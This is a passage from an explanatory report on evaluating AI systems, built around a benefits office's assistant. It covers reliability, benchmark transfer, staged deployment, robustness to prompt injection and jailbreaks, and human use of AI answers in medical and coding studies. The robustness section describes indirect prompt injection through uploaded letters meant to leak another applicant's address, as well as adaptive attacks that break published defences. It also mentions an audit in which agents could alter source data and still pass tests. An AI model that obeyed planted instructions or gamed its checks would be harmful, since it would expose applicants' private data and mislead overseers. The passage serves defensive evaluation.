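Confidence can mislead in a similar way. An assistant that is right 82% of the time and always reports 82% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but a caseworker cannot tell from its confidence which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better calibrated on both τ-bench and GAIA. The models had generally become better at separating their successes from their failures on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse.

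Their main conclusion is that reliability has improved much less than accuracy. They combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one score, which rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA over 24 months of model releases. Some of this slowness comes from the choice of metrics, because most models already scored near the maximum for tool faults and changed formats. The separate consistency results are stronger evidence, because the models had plenty of room to improve on them.

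The researchers accept that a model that never made mistakes would also be perfectly reliable, but they point out that current agents are far from that on realistic tasks, so improving accuracy alone may not be enough. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a more capable model is not necessarily more consistent.

The study used two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and a language model to judge safety. Where they could, the researchers turned off the randomness in how models choose words, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent than these. Outcomes still varied, and the researchers list server load as one possible cause, since batch size can slightly alter a model's calculations. They did not vary the load, but an office could do so by asking the same questions on a quiet evening and a busy morning.

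### Do rankings carry over?

Buyers often pick the system at the top of a public ranking, hoping it will also perform best in production. This works only if the ranking has predictive validity. Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the systems in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition between AI agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their scores on public tasks, and the organisers then scored them on hidden ones. The correlation between public and hidden scores was −0.13 in the part of the competition about carrying out tasks. It was 0.69 in the part about planning, according to *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, a paper with the same lead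 author.

The negative figure is weak evidence because the calculation includes only 13 of the competition's 149 teams. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.45, so the public ranking may have been somewhat misleading, useless or moderately helpful. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* calls the result "suggestive only" but counts it as partial support for its thesis that rankings do not transfer.

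The planning result, from 20 teams, is more informative. The teams ranked in a fairly similar order on public and hidden scores, but hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. A buyer could have used the public ranking with some confidence to choose the best available system, but could not have relied on the public scores to show that it met a minimum level of accuracy.

Vague requests can lower accuracy even more. The same paper cites an equipment-maintenance benchmark on which success fell from 80.6% to 48.6% when requests resembled the imprecise ones machine operators write. Because its staff wrote the test questions carefully, the office has reason to worry about a similar drop.

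The paper proposes ranking systems by how well their results hold up on new tasks instead of by their average score. Researchers would test systems on held-out tasks, a held-out type of equipment and reworded requests. The plan is sensible, but no experiment has been run yet. Held-out tasks are also still test tasks rather than production work, and the paper acknowledges that it has no data linking rankings to what happens in a deployed system, such as how often operators overrule it.

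### Tasks from companies that use agents

Evaluators can also bring a test closer to production by using tasks from production itself. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 94 tasks built with seven companies that use AI agents in their main business. The tasks include screening CVs, choosing electronic components within a budget and calculating the dates of clinical trial visits. Many keep the unclear instructions and scattered documents of the original work, and the companies helped decide what counts as a good result.

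The best of 14 configurations, Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code scaffold, scored 64.41 out of 100. Newer models have since appeared, so this score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The differences between scaffolds and between types of task are more useful. Opus 4.6 scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. The best configuration averaged 83.35 on procurement tasks but 35.91 on human resources tasks, so a company that needed help with hiring would learn little from the overall score.

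AlphaEval gives better evidence about real requests than most benchmarks do, but it leaves out much of what happens in production. Its agents worked in isolated test environments, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the software around a production agent is hard to reproduce. A score for a finished report also doesn't show how many reports the system could produce at once. Scoring may also miss part of the work. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) audited 25 tasks from a different work benchmark and found that in 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test.

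AlphaEval also contains little evidence on repeated runs. The researchers repeated only the best configuration, running it three times, and report a 95% confidence interval of 62.58 to 66.24, which is actually the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The usual 95% interval for the average of three runs is wider, at about 60 to 69 (4.30 × 1.83 / √3 = 4.5 points either way). The same model's scores in Cursor (61.85) and GitHub Copilot (61.31) fall inside this wider interval, so the order of the top three is uncertain. Its score in Codex falls well outside.

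### Evidence from the live system

To support a production claim, the office has to test the system it will run, under the load it will face. It can do this in stages, each riskier and more informative than the last.

In a load test, the office sends the assistant the questions from a busy Monday with their original timing, then again at one and a half times the speed. For each question, it records whether the answer was complete, correct and on time. This would distinguish North from South, whose written answers were identical. The office should repeat the test on several days. One long queue can delay dozens of requests, so 80 time-outs in a single morning are not 80 independent observations. The office can also deliberately make the document search fail, as the Princeton team did with its agents' tools, to see whether the assistant reports the failure or invents a rule.

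Next, the assistant can run in shadow mode alongside the existing process. It receives a copy of each question, while caseworkers look up the rules as before and never see its answers. The office then learns how the assistant handles real wording and the real mix of questions, without exposing applicants to its mistakes. When the assistant and a caseworker disagree, an expert has to decide which was right, because caseworkers make mistakes too. Shadow mode also misses the follow-up questions that caseworkers would ask after unclear answers, which would add to the load.

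A limited release gives the assistant to a few caseworkers first. Anthropic similarly uses small "canary" groups, but this did not prevent its three faults. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and the group sends 200, there is a 20% chance that it affects none of them, and one or two strange answers are easy to dismiss. Five caseworkers in an office of a hundred also create only about a twentieth of the full load. The office should therefore expand the release in steps and measure goodput at each one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a pilot to production.

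Monitoring has to continue after the full release, because a supplier can update the model at any time. In a survey of 27 AI companies by Lu and colleagues, 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. The office could ask the live assistant the same 200 questions every week, which makes a change in the system easier to notice because the difficulty of the questions stays the same. It also needs fresh samples of real requests to notice when the requests change. If it marks 500 fresh answers a week, the margin of error is about 3.3 percentage points either way, so one week's sample cannot reliably reveal a two-point fall. Complaints from caseworkers may reveal a fault sooner, as complaints did at Anthropic.

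The office must also be able to act on what it finds. For systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability to the Princeton study's four properties. Anthropic fixed two of its faults by undoing the changes that caused them. The office could do the same only if its contract lets it return to an earlier version, or if caseworkers can still work from the rule book for a few days.

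After a month of full use, the office might be able to write: "In the busiest hour of each working day in March, the assistant correctly answered 76% of requests within 30 seconds. We checked a random sample of 500 requests, so the true rate is probably between 72% and 80%. The supplier did not change the model during the month." If the supplier replaces the model in April, the statement remains true of March, but the office needs new measurements to make the same claim about April.

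## Robustness against deliberate attack

The March figure of 76% describes the assistant's answers to people who wanted it to work. Suppose the office now lets it read the letters and payslips that applicants upload, and search their case files. Someone may upload a letter containing text meant to make the assistant reveal another applicant's address. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material that an AI system reads while doing a task for someone else. In a jailbreak, the users themselves try to get a system to do something its designers forbid.

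The assistant's accuracy is a poor guide to whether such an attack would work, because an attacker looks for inputs that make the assistant fail and caseworkers don't. If one request in 10,000 contained an attack and every attack worked, accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points. The office could not detect a drop that small by marking 500 answers a week.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition of the worst case. Let x be a request, y the right answer, f(x) the system's answer and L the loss from giving it. An ordinary test estimates the average of L(f(x), y). A robustness test tries to estimate

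average of [ max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ],

where x′ can be any version of x that the attacker is able to produce. An evaluator can estimate the ordinary average from a few hundred sampled requests. For the worst case, the evaluator has to find the most damaging version of each request, and there are usually far too many to try. Random testing rarely finds it, just as a test on typical requests is likely to miss rare harmful behaviour.

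### The parts of a robustness claim

The draft press release calls the assistant "secure" without saying what kind of attacker it is secure against. To make a checkable claim, the office has to state five things.

| Part of the claim | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Threat model: who attacks, what they want, what they know and what they can do | An applicant who wants someone else's address, knows how the assistant works and can upload documents |
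| Required behaviour | The assistant never reveals details from another person's file |
| Number of attempts | 20 uploads per attacker |
| Fixed or adaptive attacks | Testers revise their attacks after seeing the assistant's replies |
| Safeguards | The filter that checks uploads is on, as in normal use |

Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivial to refute. For example, someone who controls the supplier's servers can make any assistant misbehave, but the office never meant its claim to cover that. Carlini and colleagues also recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep some information secret, but only if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot work it out by querying the system. The design of the office's filter fails the first condition because the supplier couldn't quickly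 replace it if it leaked.

The definition of a successful attack can change the result as much as the attacker's skill can. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if it caused a harmful action and hid that action from the user. The benefits office would count a leaked address as a failure even if the assistant told the user about it, so the competition's rule would make its assistant look safer than the office's own standard would.

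Some successful attacks also do more harm than others. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested five harmful tasks, from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate may still matter when the harm is severe.

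### No successes in 300 fixed attacks

Suppose the office takes 300 attacks at random from a large published collection, tries each once, and none succeeds. If a share p of the whole collection worked on the assistant, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. The office therefore has a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the success rate. (The earlier limit of 1.3% for 300 harmless answers was the upper end of a two-sided interval, which allows less error on that side.)

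The bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same collection in the same way. Many published attacks worked on older models, and developers may have trained newer models to resist them. The bound also doesn't cover new attacks that an attacker writes.

Attack collections can also go out of date quickly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* presents a benchmark built from a competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents. On this benchmark, attackers had a success rate near 100% against every agent tested. Anthropic has since retired it from its system cards because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Yet in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, professional testers using other attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against the previous model, Opus 4.8, with its safeguards off.

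### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Researchers had met this problem earlier with image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by slightly altering a picture. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven published defences. A year later, Carlini and colleagues advised researchers to use adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed or adjusted for the particular defence. They considered tests without such attacks "of very limited utility". An existing attack may fail against a new defence because of a problem that an attacker could fix in an afternoon.

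As with elicitation, testing a defence means working hard to get an unwelcome result. Its designers should try as hard as they can to break it, and check whether doubling the length of the search finds more successful attacks.

Many researchers who built defences for language models went back to testing them with fixed attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 of these defences with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Most of the papers introducing the defences had reported success rates near zero. For two of the defences, the rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% with adaptive ones.

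Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort this would take. Their results show that a success rate near zero for fixed attacks is very weak evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed. They don't show that a casual attacker would succeed nine times out of ten.

CAISI found a similar jump in attack success on a single model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model, the strongest of which succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed their attacks on one set of tasks and measured them on another, and the attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces. The model is now old, so the 81% figure doesn't apply to current products.

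Even an adaptive test measures only what its attackers could do. OpenAI compared GPT-Red, its automated attacker, with human attackers on a replica of an earlier prompt-injection competition. GPT-Red found a successful attack against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, and the humans did so in 13%. Testing with only the human attackers would have made GPT-5.1 look much more robust.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call these results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the model take. Real attackers usually know less, but a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed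 more often.

The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated per attempt or per submission. Participants could try an attack and look at the reply before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Overall, they succeeded in 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. A reader who compares one test's rate per attempt with another's rate per submission could see a fourfold difference where none exists.

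### What happens over many attempts

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

So the office's upper bound of 1% would be little reassurance if an attacker could upload a hundred letters. But the formula assumes that attempts are independent, which real ones rarely are, and published results often fall well below its predictions.

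| Test | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, security firm Gray Swan's benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Same test | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
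| Claude Opus 5 operating a computer, safeguards off | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

The last row shows most clearly why the formula can give too high a result. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, or 2,800 in all. About 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario, so the success rate was about 7.5% there and zero in the other 13. The average of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any scenario, and a customer whose work resembled the vulnerable one would face a much higher risk than that average.

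The formula can also give too low an estimate, because attackers learn from failure. Suppose someone's first 50 attempts all fail but reveal what the filter blocks, and the next 50 all succeed. An evaluator who measured only first attempts would put the success rate at zero. Attackers can also share what works, and others may be able to reuse it against different targets. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of the 41 scenarios and to several families of models.

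Defenders can partly limit how many attempts an attacker makes. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually cannot try as often as its testers, because repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. If the office suspends uploads from an account after three suspicious documents, a success rate after 200 attempts overstates what an attacker can do with one account. A patient attacker might still open several accounts.

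### The model, the product and the product under attack

A published attack success rate may describe a model without safeguards, a product with safeguards, or a product attacked by people who have adapted to its safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 reports the first two separately. In the card, "probes" check incoming material before the model acts on it. In browser tests, the safeguards were "auto mode", which adds a second check on the model's actions.

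| Opus 5 with extended thinking | Attempts per scenario | Safeguards off: attempts that succeeded | Safeguards off: scenarios with a success | Safeguards on: attempts that succeeded | Safeguards on: scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

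The results with safeguards off help developers measure how much protection comes from the model itself, but they may not describe anything that customers use. Claude Cowork, the product in the browser tests, never runs without safeguards, so the 3.70% applies to a configuration that exists only for testing.

Attack results for a model without safeguards don't reliably predict how the product will do with them. In the browser tests, attackers succeeded in 71 of 129 scenarios against Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards off, but in none with auto mode on. When Opus 4.8 operated a computer, they succeeded in 7 of 14 scenarios without probes and 8 of 14 with them. Saying only that safeguards were on is too vague, because their quality varies. Anthropic ran the same attacker against Opus 4.5 in a browser and measured success rates of 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with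 improved ones.

How much an adaptive test shows depends on what the attacker adapted to. For the coding tests, the attacker practised on the same scenarios with earlier models, then attacked Opus 5. It would have been a harder test of the product if the attacker had practised on Opus 5 with its probes on. Anthropic describes the browser tests as adaptive too, but doesn't say whether the testers could revise their attacks against auto mode. The zero is good evidence about the product as tested, but weaker evidence about how it would perform against attackers who have studied its safeguards.

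The zero also comes from a limited sample. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks where an attack succeeds would be 2.3%, by the same calculation as for the office's 300 attacks. Anthropic curated the scenarios, so even that bound is uncertain. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* goes further than this evidence supports. With auto mode on, only one of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, so the fall to zero could easily be chance.

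Anthropic argues that auto mode is strong because an attack has to defeat two layers. If each layer missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both if their misses were unrelated, but 5% would if the same attacks fooled both. Developers should therefore measure the combined rate instead of multiplying the separate ones.

Developers also publish similar-looking figures that can't be compared directly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which implies that about 3.7% of attacks succeeded, matching the Opus 5 browser rate with safeguards off. But VentureBeat, a technology news site, explains that OpenAI's score covers known attacks on one kind of system, whereas Anthropic's browser tests use adaptive attackers across 129 environments. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining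 8.5% is not the share of attackers who would succeed against the whole product, because OpenAI also uses classifiers and later detection to catch misuse.

Fixed attacks are still useful for checking that old weaknesses have not returned. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier testing on Astra for this purpose, then ran new rounds of automated attacks. An office could rerun fixed attacks with little effort after every update.

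### Using a result that proves no one is safe

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", because fully establishing it would mean showing that no attack works, known or unknown. Mathematical proofs can show this for some systems, but usually only for small changes to a specific set of inputs. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

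A result with stated limits can help buyers choose between products. Under the same conditions and with safeguards off, attackers succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5. This is good evidence that Opus 5 resists this kind of attacker better. Neither model is immune, which is a good reason not to call either one "secure" in a press release. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) makes a comparative claim in its title instead.

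Comparisons of models' robustness may also hold for attacks outside the original test. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. CAISI also found that robustness did not consistently rise with capability, so a buyer cannot assume that the most capable model is the most robust.

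The office can also use the attack success rate to decide how much to expose. Suppose it receives 5,000 uploads a month and expects one in 1,000 to contain an attack, or 60 attacks a year. Testers who adapted their attacks to the assistant and its filter succeeded in 1% of attempts. If the real attacks are independent and about as effective as the testers', the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ = 45%. For a rival product with a 0.1% attack success rate, it would be about 6%. The number of attacks is a guess, but the office can repeat the calculation with 10 or 600 and see whether its choice changes.

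The office should also measure how much a defence harms honest people. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the defended system's accuracy when nobody is attacking it, because a defence that makes the system much worse at its ordinary work may not be worth having. If a stricter filter blocked 2% of genuine uploads, a caseworker would have to check about 100 documents a month, compared with about five attacks. That might be acceptable if someone reads the blocked documents the same day, but not if families wait weeks for a payment.

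Sometimes the office can reduce the harm without knowing the attack rate. Anthropic warns that prompt injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act on a user's behalf. The office could use its file system, rather than rely on the assistant, to limit access to the applicant's own file while the assistant reads an upload. A planted instruction might still make the assistant give a wrong answer about that applicant, but the assistant could not fetch a stranger's address because it could not open anyone else's file.

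## Whether people can use a correct output

So far, the office has judged the assistant by its answers. In daily work, a caseworker has to turn an answer into a decision, which can go wrong even when the answer is right. She has to give the assistant the facts that matter, recognise a good answer and find it acceptable by her own standards. If she forgets to mention that an applicant's son is a student, she may get an answer that is correct for what she asked but doesn't fit the applicant's case. If the assistant suggests three rules, she may pick the wrong one. If her manager wants a legal reference for every decision, she can't use an answer that lacks one.

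Let a be the share of the assistant's answers that are correct, k the share of correct answers that caseworkers keep, and c the share of wrong answers that they put right. The share of correct decisions is then

a × k + (1 − a) × c.

With the real mix of questions, about 82.3% of the answers are correct (a). If caseworkers keep 95% of the correct answers (k) and correct half of the wrong ones (c), 87% of decisions will be correct. If they keep 85% and correct a fifth, only 73% will be. The office's test does not measure k or c.

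### A randomised trial of medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested this step with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

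The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did better than these participants, with 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the participants with models succeeded, that odds ratio means about 47% of the control group did. In their abstract, the researchers describe the participants with models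 as "no better than the control group", which is milder than this result.

The models were much less reliable at choosing a course of action. On their own they were right in 56.3% of cases, so they often had no correct answer to give participants. Participants who used them were right in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation.

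| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Command R+ did worst alone but had the highest figure in conversation, though the conversation figures have margins of about six points, so their order is uncertain. On average, a relevant condition came up in 69% of conversations, about 0.72 times the rate for the models alone. The rate in participants' final answers was at most half of that:

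94.9% × 0.72 × 0.50 = 34%.

The last factor is approximate, because a participant could name a condition that the model had never mentioned.

Missing information explains part of the first loss. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out important facts. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Two participants given the scenario of bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model recommended emergency care to the one who added that the headache had come on suddenly, and lying down in a dark room to the other.

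Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did only slightly better than picking suggestions at random. They may not have noticed the problem, since GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes.

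The trial may exaggerate the gap. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours longer answers, and most participants named only one or two conditions. They were also role-playing for £2.25, and might have asked more questions about a real illness. But real patients are often tired, frightened or in pain, which could make them worse at describing their symptoms.

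### Exam questions and simulated patients

Testing the models on exam questions would have been cheaper, but it would have predicted these failures poorly. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave the models 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored more than 80% on the exam questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the scenario right.

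The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient and consult each of the three models. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants did. Their choices also varied too little. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

A developer who relied on these simulated patients would have been far too optimistic about how well real ones would do. The simulation was also at best a weak guide to which scenarios people found hardest. Where simulated patients were ten points more accurate at choosing a course of action, real ones were only two to three points more accurate on average. For naming conditions, the researchers found no relationship. These estimates are rough because there were only ten scenarios per model (for GPT-4o and conditions, the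 slope was −0.01 ± 0.34), so a modest relationship is still possible. A more realistic simulation might also predict people's results more accurately.

### Newer models and better interviews

The trial took place between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. The researchers call their results a lower bound on performance because newer models are likely to do better on medical benchmarks, but they consider it unclear whether real users would benefit. On their group's website, Bean and colleagues summarise the trial as "chatbots still make terrible doctors", a claim that covers far more than the three models and ten scenarios they tested.

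Later studies suggest that a system can get more of the facts by asking for them. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to five versions of an agent based on Google's Gemini. In one version, the user led the conversation, as in most consumer chatbots. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were about 28% more accurate on average. The researchers counted a list as accurate if its top five included the diagnosis that the participant reported getting from a clinician. The participants had real symptoms, which makes the study more realistic than one with invented scenarios, but it did not measure what they concluded from the agent's list.

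Newer models don't always question patients before advising them. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested three models in July 2026 on four scripted cases. In 9 of the 12 model-case combinations, the model's first reply recommended self-care before the patient had answered any questions. In one case, a vomiting patient who suspected food poisoning had diabetes and had skipped insulin, a potentially fatal combination. After the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, none of the 12 first replies recommended self-care. But only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, so the instruction was more reliable at delaying advice than at getting models to ask the relevant questions.

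People may not benefit from a tool's answer even when they don't have to supply the facts of the case themselves. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 600 people in Germany read a written case, judged how urgently the patient needed care, and then saw a finished answer from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom-checking app. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% among those who saw Ada's answer, but was almost unchanged among those who saw ChatGPT's (54.8% before, 54.2% after). The researchers had picked Ada because it was one of the most accurate apps, so its advice may have been better as well as clearer. In separate interviews, some people found the amount of information overwhelming, and some accepted advice because it fitted what they already believed.

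Recent models may still give unclear answers. *CARE-Bench* (2026) includes a ChatGPT-5.5 reply from May 2026 that contains relevant medical information but doesn't make it easy for an ordinary reader to see what to do, though this is a single example. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), an October study on the Google Health App, found that participants who used a structured agent to prepare for a doctor's appointment more often reported feeling prepared than those who used a plain chatbot. Participants may have felt prepared without understanding the advice.

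Users with relevant training may get much more out of a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Caseworkers may be more like these students than like the general public, because they know which facts usually matter.

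None of these studies repeats the full comparison with 2026 models and members of the public, which would test the model alone, people using it and people without it. The 2024 trial therefore shows that a model can be accurate on its own without making its users accurate, but not how often this happens with current products. Some current products also give wrong advice even when their users have made no mistake. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used written cases to test a health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In 52% of emergencies, the tool recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

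### Code that passes its tests but not its review

Experts can also reject an output that an automated test accepts. SWE-bench Verified, the set of software repairs mentioned earlier, scores each repair by running tests that the model can't see. In a real project, a maintainer also has to decide whether to accept the change.

In a March 2026 study, METR asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI agents. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. METR counted a change as accepted only if it also passed the automated tests. After adjusting for how strict or inconsistent the maintainers were, METR found that their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated pass rate.

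To make this adjustment, METR had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Without the adjustment, the average gap would have been 35 points.

The adjustment is sensible, but it relies on a human rate estimated from only 47 changes. The 95% Wilson interval for that rate is about 54% to 80%, so a raw rate of 34% could become anything from 43% to 63% after adjustment. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty.

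The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some didn't fix the original problem. Badly written code may still work, and clearer instructions could perhaps help an agent avoid writing it. But a change that breaks other code or doesn't fix the original problem is incorrect in a way the tests didn't detect.

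METR says better instructions might solve many of the problems, so it doesn't claim that the agents lack the ability to pass review. It also doesn't claim to compare AI with people on equal terms, because the agents had one attempt, whereas human programmers can revise their work after feedback. It doesn't claim that benchmarks are uninformative either. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the changes came from an older version of Epoch AI's scaffold. Epoch AI reports that its later upgrade improved scores significantly, but higher test scores don't necessarily mean that maintainers would accept more of the changes.

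### Tests that reject correct work

Automated tests can also make a system look worse than it is. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which engineers reviewed 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The o3 model had not consistently solved any of these 138 in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of them had serious faults in the tests or the problem description.

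In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test tried to load a function named "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description hadn't requested. For example, one description covered a single bug, while the tests covered three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

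The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, and faulty tests can make a problem hard. It amounts to about 82 problems, so at least about 16% of the 500 are faulty. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. If none of the 82 were solvable from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so much of the gap between that score and 100% might have come from faults in the benchmark.

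But contamination can raise scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the option from a later version of the software. There is no reason to expect this increase to cancel out the effect of the faulty tests.

The audit also matters for METR's result, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. The sample was small and not random, so METR may have missed other valid changes. If it did, the true gap between test scores and maintainers' decisions is smaller than 24 points.

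Replacing a benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as an alternative in February 2026, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken too.

### Trying the assistant on caseworkers

The benefits office could check its own marking by asking caseworkers to review 100 of the 885 answers that its key marked right and all 115 that it marked wrong. Suppose the caseworkers find 10 of the 100 unusable, perhaps because those answers leave out a deadline, and 23 of the 115 acceptable. The estimated number of usable answers would then be 885 × 0.9 + 23 ≈ 820, or 82% of the total instead of the 88.5% that the key marked right.

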